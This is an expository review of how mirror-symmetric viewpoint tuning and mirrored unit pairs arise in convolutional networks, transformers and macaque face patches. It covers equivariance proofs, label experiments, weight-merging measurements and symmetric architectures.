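In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, Farzmahdi and colleagues found a sharp jump for faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals. The index was below 0.1, and sometimes negative, throughout the convolutional layers. From the first fully connected layer on, it was above 0.6. (A fully connected unit has a separate weight for every unit at every position of the layer before, so it can combine evidence from the whole picture.)

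The other four categories didn't show this jump. Cars and boats scored high from the first convolutional layer onwards, while fruits and flowers scored low in every layer. The researchers attribute the differences to the shapes of the objects. A car, especially a Volkswagen Beetle, has roughly the same outline at the front and back, so its left and right profiles look almost the same and even simple filters respond to them alike. Fruits and flowers look similar from every side, so the responses to them have little viewpoint tuning that could be symmetric. Faces and animals are the informative cases because they have only one plane of symmetry, between their left and right halves, and look symmetric only from the front.

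In an untrained AlexNet with random weights, the index stayed roughly level across layers, without the jump. This control matters because Baek and colleagues reported in 2021 that untrained networks contain units with mirror-symmetric tuning for faces. Farzmahdi's team found such units too, but many had lopsided responses. The original rule required a unit to respond most strongly to a profile or half-profile, so a unit could pass even if it barely responded to the opposite view. In the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, 86 units passed that rule, but only 4 passed a stricter one that also required the second-strongest response to be to the opposite view and the weakest to the front. In the trained network, 14 passed the stricter rule. Chance can therefore produce a few mirror-symmetric units, but it doesn't explain the change in the layer as a whole.

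### How pooling removes left and right

The jump occurs at the fully connected layer, where the network starts to combine all positions, so it might depend on a special pattern in that layer's learned weights. To check, the researchers replaced the layer with a plain average over positions, which gives one number per unit of the last convolutional layer. The index was very similar, so whatever produces the symmetry must already exist in the convolutional layers, in a form that averaging can reveal.

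Their explanation is that the maps of activations are equivariant to mirroring. Let $f(x)$ be the maps that the picture $x$ produces, let $g$ be mirroring, and let $h$ be the average of each map over its positions. If $f(gx) = g f(x)$, then

$$h\big(f(gx)\big) = h\big(g f(x)\big) = h\big(f(x)\big)$$

The first step uses equivariance. The second holds because mirroring only rearranges the numbers in a map, which doesn't change their average. For example, a unit that responds to noses facing either way might have the activations (0, 3, 1, 0) along a row, and (0, 1, 3, 0) for the mirrored picture. The average is 1 in both cases. The same proof works for the maximum.

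A fully connected unit need not average evenly. If it gives a map the weight $w(p)$ at position $p$, measured from the centre, its input from the mirrored picture is

$$\sum_p w(p)\, f(-p) = \sum_p w(-p)\, f(p)$$

This equals its input from the original whenever the weight grid is its own mirror image, $w(p) = w(-p)$. The grids in AlexNet's first fully connected layer are highly symmetric, more so than those in the convolutional layers.

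The researchers also measured the equivariance directly. For 2,025 pictures, they correlated the maps for the mirrored picture with the mirrored maps for the original:

$$r_{\text{equivariance}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r\big(f(g x_i),\; g f(x_i)\big)$$

In the trained AlexNet, equivariance to horizontal flips rose across the convolutional layers. It was lower for vertical flips and lower still for 90° rotations. The untrained network's first layer was more equivariant than the trained network's, probably because random filters have no strong orientation, but its later layers were less equivariant.

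Symmetric test objects could have caused some of this rise, so the researchers repeated the measurement on ImageNet photographs and found an equally large one. On random noise, the trained network still showed slightly more equivariance to horizontal mirroring, while the untrained network scored zero for every transformation. This small difference must come from the learned weights, because noise has no symmetry.

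### The same digits with different labels

A trained AlexNet differs from an untrained one in too many ways to show which aspects of training matter. Farzmahdi and colleagues therefore trained a small network, with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, on each of four image datasets. CIFAR-10 contains animals and vehicles. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers cropped to single digits, most of which are asymmetric. The other two are versions of SVHN with half of the digits mirrored. Mirrored digits keep their original labels in symSVHN but have ten additional classes of their own in asymSVHN.

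| Training set | Classes | Label of a mirrored picture | Test accuracy | Mirror-symmetric tuning for faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | the same | 81% | considerable |
| SVHN | 10 | no mirrored pictures | 89% | very low |
| symSVHN | 10 | the same | 83% | similar to CIFAR-10 |
| asymSVHN | 20 | a different one | 80% | low, similar to SVHN |

The comparison between CIFAR-10 and SVHN alone would prove little, since the two sets differ in almost everything and the researchers used different optimisers for them. SVHN and symSVHN differ in their pictures too. But symSVHN and asymSVHN contain exactly the same pictures, so merely seeing mirrored digits can't explain why only one of the two networks became strongly mirror-symmetric. What differs is whether the task rewards ignoring direction. (The asymSVHN network also needs 20 outputs instead of 10, which seems unlikely to matter much.)

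The digits 0 and 8 look nearly the same in a mirror, so the asymSVHN network had to separate almost identical classes, which may have lowered its accuracy. The study also reports only one trained network per set, and its error bars reflect variation among the 25 test objects, not among training runs. A fluke still seems unlikely, because two separately trained networks came out high and two came out low, each as the explanation predicts.

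The CIFAR-10 and symSVHN networks treated left and right profiles of faces alike, although none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is a human face and the symSVHN network was trained only on digits. What they learned must therefore be fairly general, more like symmetric responses to small shapes than a link between two views of a particular object. The CIFAR-10 network learned this without mirrored copies of its training pictures, which are often added to enlarge a training set.

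The experiment gives less evidence about how the networks achieve this, because the researchers measured equivariance in AlexNet, not in the digit networks. The symSVHN network could have learned separate detectors for strokes that lean left and right, and combined them in its first fully connected layer. A similar experiment on dogs would help. One could give left-facing and right-facing dogs of each breed separate labels, retrain InceptionV1, and look for the units of the dog head circuit. If the network normally combines separate cases, the oriented detectors should still appear, and those that combine both orientations should become rare.

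### Parts without their arrangement

A unit might respond alike to the two profiles of a face because it detects the whole arrangement of eyes, nose and chin facing either way, or because a few local parts are enough. To separate these possibilities, the researchers covered random parts of each picture with gray, 5,000 times per picture, and recorded how strongly the unit responded to each masked version. Averaging the masks, weighted by the response, gives a map of the pixels that most affect the response.

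The test covered 225 units of AlexNet's first fully connected layer, one for each object, chosen for their symmetric tuning. When only the most important pixels were kept, the responses across the nine views stayed close to those for the full pictures. When those pixels were removed, the symmetric tuning disappeared. This held for thresholds from 10% to 90% of the pixels.

Next, the researchers cut out the most important 25% of the pixels and moved the connected pieces to random places. This time they tested the 5% most symmetric units for each object, about 200 units. These units largely kept their mirror-symmetric tuning on the shuffled pictures, so the arrangement of the parts contributed little to it.

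One would expect this behaviour from units that respond to a jumble of eyes, fur and snout, but not from InceptionV1's head-with-neck units, which respond to a head only on the correct side of the neck. But each piece kept its direction when it moved. A left-pointing nose still pointed left, so AlexNet could have separate detectors for left-pointing and right-pointing noses that it joins later. Farzmahdi and colleagues note that a local part must either look symmetric, like a car wheel seen from the side, or produce an equivariant map, as a nose would if a unit marked every nose in profile whichever way it pointed. Such a unit has either joined the two cases or ignored the difference between them from the start.

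### Why a mirrored pair fails the equivariance measure

The equivariance measure can't detect oriented pairs because it mirrors each unit's map without swapping maps between units. Suppose units A and B respond to left-facing and right-facing heads, and each has a row of four cells. A left-facing head gives A the activations (0, 1, 0, 0) and B only zeros. The mirrored picture gives A only zeros and B the activations (0, 0, 1, 0). A and B are a perfect mirrored pair, but the measure compares A's mirrored map with A's new map, which is all zeros, and likewise compares B only with itself. The correlation over all eight cells is −0.14. Swapping the two units, a permutation of the channels, would raise it to 1.

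A low score in an early or middle layer is therefore no evidence against separate detectors. A high score, however, shows that single units respond alike to a part and its mirror image, at mirrored positions. The test with plain averaging supports this for AlexNet's last convolutional layer. After averaging, a mirrored pair of detectors still gives different outputs for the two views, (0.25, 0) for a left-facing head and (0, 0.25) for a right-facing one. If most of that layer consisted of unjoined pairs, the score should have stayed low.

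Both mechanisms can still hold at different depths. Unit 418 of mixed4b, which joins the two directions in the dog head circuit, takes its inputs from left-facing and right-facing heads through weight grids that mirror each other. With $L$ and $R$ for the two kinds of input and positions along one row, its input is

$$u(p) = \sum_d \big[\, W(d)\, L(p+d) + W(-d)\, R(p+d) \,\big]$$

Mirroring the picture turns $L(q)$ into $R(-q)$ and $R(q)$ into $L(-q)$. Substituting these turns $u(p)$ into $u(-p)$, so the joined unit's map is mirrored but otherwise unchanged. The joined unit would pass the equivariance measure, although each of its inputs fails it. A later average over positions would remove the remaining left-right difference, which is where the dog's head is in the picture.

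A union over cases would make equivariance rise with depth, provided the joins happen before the last convolutional layer. Equivariance would also rise if the network's later units relied on symmetric parts or ignored arrangement. In AlexNet, the symmetric weight grids and the shuffling test favour these simpler explanations, though only for the late, highly symmetric units that the researchers selected. The weights of the dog head circuit favour a union in the middle of InceptionV1. The label experiment favours neither explanation, since both mechanisms satisfy a task that ignores direction.

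### Other architectures

Farzmahdi and colleagues measured the index in six more convolutional networks. VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt are ImageNet classifiers, VGGFace identifies people, EIG recovers the 3D shape and texture of a face from a picture, and HMAX is a shallow model of visual cortex. In all six, the index peaked at a fully connected or average-pooling layer. They didn't test InceptionV1, but it also ends with an average over positions, so it should behave the same way.

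The vision transformer ViT did not show this pattern. It cuts a picture into patches and lets each patch draw on all the others in every layer, so it combines distant positions from the first layer rather than starting at a single late step. ViT was also trained on ImageNet, so the labels alone don't determine where in a network the symmetry appears.

The peak was also much lower in VGGFace than in VGG16, despite their similar architecture. In the published exchange with the reviewers of *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, the researchers suggest that training to identify people may emphasise only the higher-level features of a face, whereas training to recognise objects may produce a more detailed, view-dependent representation. In VGGFace, two views of the same face were on average 0.70 apart, and two different faces seen from the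 same angle were 0.84 apart. The order was reversed in VGG16, where the distance was 0.93 between views and 0.58 between faces. VGGFace is therefore less sensitive to viewpoint than VGG16, but its distance of 0.70 between views is still substantial.

### Face patches in the macaque brain

The study's original question was about macaques, which have several small regions of cortex, called face patches, whose neurons respond mainly to faces. *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System* (Freiwald and Tsao, 2010) compared recordings from four of these patches. In the middle patches, ML and MF, neurons preferred a particular view of the head. In AL, further forward, many neurons responded alike to mirrored views but differently to the front view. In AM, further forward still, responses depended on whose face it was and hardly on the view.

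When Farzmahdi's team compared these recordings with AlexNet, the middle patches most resembled the last convolutional layers, and AL the first fully connected layer. The researchers also split each layer's response into a part that stays the same when the picture is mirrored and a part that changes sign. The unchanged part accounted for nearly all of the resemblance to AL and AM, while the other part contributed more to the resemblance to the middle patches. The stages therefore occur in a similar order in the network and the monkey, but this doesn't show that a mirror-symmetric stage is necessary. They point out that earlier models go directly from view-specific to view-invariant responses.

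*View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning* (2016) gives an older explanation that doesn't require labels. It models a neuron that learns by Oja's rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. If the neuron is trained on a face turning from side to side, its weights $w$ become either symmetric or antisymmetric. For an image $x$ and its mirror image $gx$, this means $w \cdot gx$ equals $w \cdot x$ in the symmetric case and $-\,w \cdot x$ in the antisymmetric case. Squaring the response removes the sign, so the neuron responds equally to both profiles.

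Squaring an antisymmetric response is a union over two cases in disguise. With $z = w \cdot x$,

$$z^2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)^2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)^2$$

The first term responds to one profile and the second to the other, much as the complex Gabor units in InceptionV1 combine two filters with opposite weights. But the explanation requires Oja's rule and a nonlinearity close to squaring, and a related learning method, independent component analysis, did not produce the symmetry. According to Farzmahdi and colleagues, this model is also symmetric only about the centre of the picture, whereas in trained convolutional networks, as in AL, the symmetry holds across the visual field.

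### Could brightness explain the symmetry?

A harder objection is that mirror symmetry can come from simple image properties. In *A Unifying Model for Discordant and Concordant Results in Human Neuroimaging Studies*, Revsine, Gonzalez-Castillo and colleagues (2024) found that the brightness and contrast of face photographs vary symmetrically around the frontal view. They also built a network with random connections that spread more widely across the two hemispheres with each layer. Its later layers seemed mirror-symmetric even though none of its units was tuned to faces.

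The result depended on the measure of dissimilarity. Suppose for simplicity that every unit responds in proportion to brightness, which is 1 for each profile and 2 for the front. The three lists of activations are then multiples of one another, so their correlations are all 1 and their distances are all 0. But if we first subtract each unit's average over the three views, the brightness values become −1/3 for each profile and 2/3 for the front. The correlation is still 1 between the two profiles, but is now −1 between either profile and the front. The corresponding distances are 0 and 2, which give an index of 1 even though no unit recognises a face.

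Whether mirror symmetry appears in human brain scans also seems to depend on the analysis. *Resolving discrepant conclusions regarding the representation of mirror-symmetric face views* (2023) reports that one set of scans showed mirror symmetry when the researchers subtracted averages, but not when they used correlations without subtracting them.

Farzmahdi and colleagues subtract averages, so their index may be affected by this problem. They had equalised the brightness and contrast of the objects, and they found the same trends when they repeated the AlexNet analysis without rescaling the units. In *Understanding visual symmetry-related responses in brains and machines*, Ramirez, Katti and Bandettini (2025) reply that equalising a picture as a whole doesn't remove the confounds, because primate vision gives more weight to the centre of the picture and pretrained networks also rely more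 on features there. It is unclear how much of the 0.6 for AlexNet comes from these confounds.

A bias in brightness is a much less plausible explanation for the digit experiment. The symSVHN and asymSVHN networks have the same architecture, and the researchers tested both on the same rendered faces, so any such bias was the same for both. Training on different labels could conceivably change how strongly a network responds to brightness, but there is no obvious reason why giving mirrored digits separate labels would reduce that response.

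## Mirrored units in other architectures: theory and measurements

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks, an idea they called universality. If they are right, the dog head circuit should have counterparts outside InceptionV1. Their evidence came from simpler features and did not include the dog head circuit. They found both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other.

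They called this evidence anecdotal. Two units can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. A fur texture detector and a dog body detector, for example, are active on many of the same photographs. So they said better evidence would require characterising a feature carefully in several networks, finding related features over several layers of each, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Nobody seems to have done this for left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

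Later researchers have mostly studied whether the units of a trained network come in mirrored pairs, regardless of what the units detect. This is easier to measure and can be partly settled by proof. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, Olah and colleagues had already reported at least some equivariance in every model they studied that was trained on natural images, but they gave no counts.

### Swapped pairs and symmetric units

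Suppose that mirroring an image only permutes the activations of a layer's units, each averaged over all positions. Let $x$ be the list of these averages and $P$ the permutation, so that the mirrored image gives $Px$. Mirroring twice restores the original image, so applying $P$ twice must return every unit to its place. This rules out longer cycles, such as one in which A moves to B, B to C and C to A. Each unit therefore either stays in place, which makes it its own mirror image, or swaps with one other unit.

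Now let a later output be a weighted sum, $y = c + \sum_a w_a x_a$, and suppose that it is the same for every image and its mirror image. The symmetric units contribute equally to both sums and cancel. Writing $a'$ for the partner of $a$, what remains is

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} (w_a - w_{a'})(x_a - x_{a'}) = 0$$

If the differences $x_a - x_{a'}$ vary independently from image to image, the sum stays at zero only when $w_a = w_{a'}$ for every pair. Each pair then contributes $w_a(x_a + x_{a'})$, which is a union over two cases.

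Suppose a network has a mirrored pair of units, $l$ and $r$, for left-facing and right-facing heads, and one symmetric unit, $s$, for fur. If a left-facing dog gives the activations $(l, r, s) = (3, 0, 2)$, its mirror image gives $(0, 3, 2)$.

| Weights for $(l, r, s)$ | Output for the dog | Output for its mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 4 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 4 | 4 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 4 | 4 |

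The last row limits what the derivation can show. An output that ignores the left- and right-facing detectors and relies on fur is just as invariant as one that combines them, so an invariant network need not have such detectors at all. If it does, and the left-facing one contributes to an invariant output, its right-facing partner must contribute equally.

Units inside the network also have positions, and the weights between layers must be consistent with the mirroring. Bökman and Kahl (2023) state this condition, known as the kernel constraint, in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*. It extends the equations given earlier for the mirrored pairs of the dog head circuit to every unit, counting a symmetric unit as its own partner. If two connected units are both symmetric, the grid of weights between them must be its own mirror image. If only the later unit has a partner, the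 two partners receive the same inputs through flipped grids, as the human-beside-animal detectors do. If only the earlier unit has a partner, the result is a joined unit like 418. If both have partners, the weights can form two pathways. The circuits that Olah's team read by hand thus cover most of the possibilities, though the constraint doesn't determine which of them a network will use or how often.

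### When must a network have this structure?

The ReLU rules out most of the ways mirroring an image could mix a layer's activations beyond swapping units. Suppose that two units have the sums $u$ and $v$ before the ReLU, and that for the mirrored image the first unit's sum is $u + v$. With $u = 1$ and $v = -1$, the mirrored sum is 0, so the unit's activation is 0. But the two original activations are 1 and 0, so applying the same rule after the ReLU would give 1. Bökman and Kahl give a short proof that an invertible linear rule still holds after the ReLU only if it reorders the units and perhaps multiplies each by a positive factor. The factor allows one unit in a mirrored pair to be twice as active as the other, with half the outgoing weight.

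This still assumes that every layer transforms in an orderly way, but a network can be invariant as a whole even when some layers don't. Bökman and Kahl's simplest counterexample is a network with two inputs and one hidden unit. The hidden unit is connected only to the left input, and its weight to the output is zero. The output is therefore always zero, and swapping the inputs doesn't change it, even though the hidden unit has no mirrored partner. The example is contrived, and replacing the unit with one that doesn't depend on either input would make the hidden layer symmetric. But trained networks do contain units that never affect the output.

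Two of their other examples are closer to real classifiers. In one, the network has too few units. Suppose it has to compute $|x|$, which is the same for $x$ and $-x$, with a single hidden unit. A symmetric layer can do no better than output zero everywhere. An asymmetric unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is right for all positive $x$, which halves the average error if positive and negative inputs are equally common. With a second hidden unit, a symmetric layer can compute $|x|$ exactly, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$. This is the same union as in the toy version of the dog head circuit.

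The other example is a feature that always occurs in both directions in the same picture. Elephant skin is a plausible case, because its wrinkles run in many directions at once, so a detector for one direction is enough. In the equation above, $x_a$ and $x_{a'}$ are then equal for every picture, and the weights can take any values. The same may be true of dog fur, but it is less plausible for heads, since most photographs of a single dog show its head facing one way.

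Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved a much more general positive result in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. If a network is exactly equivariant as a whole and its weights are identifiable, then each of its layers is equivariant too. Weights are identifiable if any other weights that compute the same function differ from them only by harmless changes, such as renumbering the units of a layer. For networks with inactive or duplicate units, they apply this condition to a smaller network without those units.

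If a classifier is invariant to mirroring, mirroring every filter in it doesn't change the function it computes. The new network's output for a picture is the old network's output for the mirrored picture, which by invariance is the same as the old network's output for the original picture. If the weights are identifiable, the original and mirrored weights differ only in how the units are numbered, so each unit's mirrored version was already in its layer.

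The theorem's conditions exclude InceptionV1 for now. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for several activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent, but have only partial results for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is that $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, so two units together can pass a signal on unchanged, which allows different weights to compute the same function. The theorem also doesn't cover the skip connections of residual networks, and it requires exact symmetry, while trained networks are only roughly symmetric. It doesn't establish how many units will be paired and how many symmetric, or how training would find such weights.

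If a version of the theorem held for InceptionV1, both members of a mirrored pair would have to be in the same branch, because units can be renumbered only within a branch. The feedback loop that may cause branch specialisation is a separate reason to expect this.

### Merging a network with its mirror image

Bökman and Kahl also measured how close trained networks come to this structure. They mirrored all the filters in a copy of a network, then searched for the renumbering of its units that best aligned it with the original, matching units by how similarly they responded to the training pictures. Then they averaged the two networks' weights and tested the merged network.

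As a simplified example, suppose one unit has the filter (3, 1, 0) and its partner has (0, 1, 3). Mirroring swaps the two filters, renumbering the units swaps them back, and averaging the result with the original changes nothing. A unit with the filter (3, 1, 0) and no partner would be averaged with its own mirror image, giving (1.5, 1, 1.5), and the network would lose a direction-specific detector. The drop in accuracy after merging, as a share of the accuracy before, therefore indicates how far the network is from consisting only of mirrored pairs and symmetric units.

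They trained up to 24 copies of each version of VGG11, a fairly simple convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. They also tested single copies of ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. In some versions they added a penalty for giving a picture and its mirror image different class scores. The mirror difference in the table is the size of that difference relative to the scores.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Mirror difference | Loss after merging |
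|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | no flipped pictures | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| VGG11 | random flips | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| VGG11 | random flips and penalty | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| VGG11 with built-in pairs | random flips | 89.9% | almost 0 | 0.1% |
| ResNet50, older recipe | random flips | 76.1% | 0.23 | 3.8% |
| ResNet50, newer recipe | random flips | 80.3% | 0.28 | 5.5% |
| ResNet50, older recipe | random flips and penalty | 75.4% | 0.07 | 0.5% |

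The networks trained with the penalty are nearly as easy to merge as the one with built-in pairs. The penalty does not refer to individual units, so this is good evidence that a network pushed towards invariance develops pairs and symmetric units by itself.

The results for ordinary training are mixed. Merging two separately trained VGG11s lowers accuracy by 5.1%, only slightly more than merging a VGG11 trained with random flips with its own mirror image. The difference is much larger for ResNet50. Merging it with its mirror image lowers accuracy by 2.9 percentage points with the older training recipe and 4.4 with the newer one, compared with a reported 20 points for two separately trained networks. The ordinarily trained networks seemed to contain a mixture of paired and symmetric units.

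The results for four ResNet50s trained without class labels are harder to explain. All four training methods encourage similar responses to altered versions of a picture, including flipped ones, and three of the networks had a smaller mirror difference than either ordinary ResNet50. Yet merging reduced their performance by 8% to 17%. Either they achieve rough invariance without neat pairs, or the search failed to find the pairs. The search does make mistakes, even in networks where the researchers had built in the pairs.

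Part of the remaining asymmetry comes from the size of the pictures. Layers with a stride of 2 move their filters two cells at a time. In a row of four cells, such a filter might be centred on cells 1 and 3, and after mirroring, those places hold the contents of cells 4 and 2. In a row of five, it is centred on cells 1, 3 and 5, which mirroring maps onto one another. ImageNet classifiers usually take pictures 224 pixels wide, which stays even through several halvings. Mirroring all the filters of the ResNet50 trained with the older recipe lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6%. When Bökman and Kahl trained one on pictures 225 pixels wide, its accuracy was 76.4% both before and after mirroring. Its mirror difference also fell to 0.16, but the accuracy loss from merging rose to 5.6%, so the two measures don't always change in the same direction.

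Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023), in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*, found the same problem in networks with built-in rotation and reflection symmetry, where changing the input size by one pixel can make an exact symmetry approximate. InceptionV1 also takes 224-pixel images and halves their width five times, so its mirrored pairs were very unlikely to be perfect mirror images.

None of these measurements shows what the paired units detect. A network could merge well with its mirror image because it has mirrored edge and texture detectors, even if it has no detectors for left-facing animals.

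### Mirrored filters and swapping attention heads

Shahverdi and colleagues studied individual units in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. Some networks classified the pictures, and others were autoencoders, which reproduced them. The networks were not convolutional, so each of the 64 first-layer units had a filter as large as the whole picture. The second half of training added a penalty for treating mirrored pictures inconsistently.

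When the first layer used the hyperbolic tangent, most filters were either symmetric or had a mirrored copy. Some copies had the opposite sign, which is possible because $\tanh(-u) = -\tanh(u)$. With GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, the pattern was less regular. In the autoencoder, many filters had a negated copy that was not mirrored. GELU shares the identity $\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x) = x$ with the ReLU, so a filter and its negated copy together let the network pass information on unchanged, which is useful for reproducing an image.

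To measure the symmetry of whole layers, the researchers fitted a matrix that predicted a layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original. They used 100,000 samples of random noise to fit it and another 100,000 to test it. As a comparison, they did the same for pictures turned upside down, which the networks had not been trained to treat alike. These are the median relative errors for the two classifiers:

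| Point in the network | Left-right, tanh | Upside down, tanh | Left-right, GELU | Upside down, GELU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first layer | 0.077 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| After the next set of weights | 0.054 | 0.38 | 0.064 | 0.42 |

With GELU, the left-right error falls by about two thirds after the next set of weights combines the units. So a layer can contain mirror-symmetric information even if its units do not form neat mirrored pairs. The same could be true of a ReLU network, so counting mirrored units in InceptionV1 might underestimate its symmetry.

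The same team trained an autoencoder with eight attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that determine how much information it takes from each image patch. When they mirrored the input, most heads' attention patterns were roughly mirrored too. Two heads also swapped patterns with each other, as a mirrored pair of units would. This is a single example in a tiny model, judged by eye, but it shows that the permutation argument can apply to components other than convolutional units.

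All these networks were trained with a penalty for asymmetry, so they show what symmetric networks look like inside but are poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces the same structure.

### Symmetry in average weights

Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, examined standard classifiers without adding a penalty. For each convolutional layer, they averaged all the weight grids and measured how much the mean grid changed under the seven rotations and reflections of a square. In VGG-16 and Inception-V3, a later relative of InceptionV1, the mean grids were highly symmetric in most layers after the first. They were not symmetric in an untrained VGG-16, so the symmetry comes from training.

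Mirrored pairs would produce this symmetric mean, but so could many unrelated directions that cancel. The kernel constraint gives every grid a flipped counterpart somewhere in the layer, which makes the mean of all the grids symmetric. For example, (3, 1, 0) and its mirror image (0, 1, 3) average to (1.5, 1, 1.5). But (3, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 3) average to (1.5, 2.5, 1.5), which is also symmetric, although neither grid mirrors the other.

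Results for other tasks suggest that the cancelling happens in practice. A VGG-16 trained on house numbers also had symmetric mean grids in most layers, although a mirrored digit is usually not a valid digit. Farzmahdi and colleagues had found very little mirror-symmetric tuning in their smaller network trained on the same data. Evidently, a network can have a symmetric mean without treating mirrored pictures alike. By contrast, the mean grids of a VGG-16 trained to count the heads in a picture were much less symmetric.

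Alsallakh and colleagues also noticed that random horizontal flips during training made the mean grids more symmetric, but they give no figures. In ResNet-18, the symmetry dropped sharply at stride-2 layers, which they attribute to the same mismatch with 224-pixel images.

### Transformers and small transformations

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) compared 410 image classifiers and found no significant difference in equivariance between convolutional networks and transformers at the same level of accuracy, even though convolution builds in equivariance to shifts. After training, some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. More accurate models tended to be more equivariant whatever their architecture, and model size, the amount of data and the training recipe could matter more than a change in architecture.

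The transformations were shifts, rotations and shears. The method measures how quickly a network's output changes under very small transformations, such as a rotation by a tiny fraction of a degree. It can't test mirroring, because a picture can't be slightly mirrored. The finding therefore supports the broader point that architecture alone doesn't determine which symmetries a network learns, but it isn't evidence that transformers contain mirrored pairs. The mirror-symmetric tuning measured in ConvNeXt and ViT, described earlier, is more relevant, though it also concerns whole layers.

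### Did the training include flipped photographs?

Many image classifiers learn from photographs that the training program flips at random. Howard (2013), in *Some Improvements on Deep Convolutional Neural Network Based Image Classification*, writes that the previous ImageNet classification system used horizontal flipping, among other transformations, to capture "reflection invariance".

It is unclear whether InceptionV1 was trained on mirrored images. Szegedy and colleagues describe training on patches that cover 8% to 100% of a photograph, with varying proportions, and on pictures with altered colours and lighting, citing Howard for the colour changes. They don't mention flips in training, although they used mirrored crops at test time. They write that their sampling methods changed substantially in the months before the competition, and that it is hard to say which single recipe works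 best. Random flips were common, so they may have used them without thinking to mention it.

This matters because photographs are not mirror-symmetric. Writing and clock faces look wrong in a mirror, most people hold tools in their right hand, and photographers may prefer animals to face one way. Suppose most photographs of one breed showed the dog facing left. Training without flips could then give the left-facing head detector a larger weight for that breed than the right-facing one. Flips remove this imbalance by making each photograph equally likely to appear either way round.

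Bökman and Kahl also use flips to argue why ordinary training should produce mirrored pairs. If a second network starts from mirrored weights and trains on the mirrored version of every picture, it ends up as an exact mirror image of the first. If the training set is symmetric, this second run was just as likely as the first. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that networks trained in the same way mostly differ only in how their units are numbered. If that is right, the network and its mirror image also differ mainly in numbering, so most units have a mirrored partner or are symmetric. The imperfect merging results suggest that the conjecture holds only roughly.

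Some mirror symmetry can develop without flips. The CIFAR-10 network in the experiments on mirrored views was trained without them and still became mirror-symmetric in its later layers. In Bökman and Kahl's VGG11s, adding flips reduced the mirror difference from 0.41 to 0.28 and the loss after merging by one percentage point, so flips helped only modestly.

If InceptionV1 did train on flipped photographs, its mirrored dog head detectors are less surprising, because a left-facing detector without a partner would have been useful for only one of the two versions of each profile photograph. But flips alone would not explain why the network detects direction, since a detector that responds to a jumble of dog features in any arrangement works equally well on flipped photographs. Retraining InceptionV1 several times with and without flips, and counting the mirrored pairs in each block, would show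 how much of the pattern depends on flipping.

### Building the pairs in

Networks often learn approximate mirror symmetry, so designers can impose it from the start. In the VGG11 experiment, building in mirrored pairs halved the number of parameters from 9.2 million to 4.6 million, and accuracy stayed about the same. These networks usually still need as much computation as ordinary ones, because they use each stored weight twice.

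Bökman, Nordström and Kahl (2025), in *Flopping for FLOPs*, found a way to save computation as well. For each pair they replace the two activations with a sum and a difference:

$$u = \frac{x_a + x_{a'}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{x_a - x_{a'}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Mirroring the picture leaves $u$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $v$. For a dog head pair, $u$ measures how much evidence there is for a head, and $v$ measures which way it faces. A feature in the next layer that stays unchanged under mirroring can't take input directly from $v$, because it would then change when the picture is mirrored. Likewise, a sign-reversing feature can't take input directly from $u$. If the inputs and outputs are split evenly between the two kinds, half of the possible weights are therefore zero, so a layer with four inputs and four outputs needs only 8 multiplications instead of 16.

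ReLU and GELU commute with swapping the two members of a pair but not with reversing a sign, so the network converts each $u$ and $v$ back to a pair, applies the activation function, and converts the result to a sum and a difference again. The final classifier receives only the features that mirroring leaves unchanged, which is equivalent to the rule of equal weights from the derivation.

Bökman and colleagues tested the design on ImageNet in a vision transformer (ViT), a convolutional network (ConvNeXt), and ResMLP, which has neither attention nor convolutions after its first layer. The table gives accuracy and billions of operations per picture.

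| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Built-in accuracy | Ordinary operations | Built-in operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H | 84.6% | 84.4% | 168.0 | 87.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 82.6% | 82.6% | 60.0 | 30.3 |
| ResMLP-L24 | 80.4% | 81.5% | 63.3 | 31.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 79.7% | 76.8% | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| ResMLP-S24 | 79.4% | 74.9% | 6.0 | 3.1 |

In the large models, imposing the symmetry roughly halves the computation with little or no loss of accuracy. The gain for ResMLP-L24 is doubtful, because the ordinary version did unexpectedly badly. The actual speed-up is smaller, at 16% for ViT-H. Small models lose several points of accuracy, and the small ViT failed to train. The researchers suggest that training recipes designed for models with twice as many parameters may be too restrictive for the small symmetric ones. That may explain part of the loss, but an ordinary ResMLP with about as many parameters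 and operations as the symmetric ResMLP-S24 still reached 76.6%.

The best model was a ViT-H with symmetric layers only in its first half, at 85.0%. The difference is only 0.4 points and each result comes from a single training run, which is not enough to conclude that strict symmetry is more useful early in a network than late.

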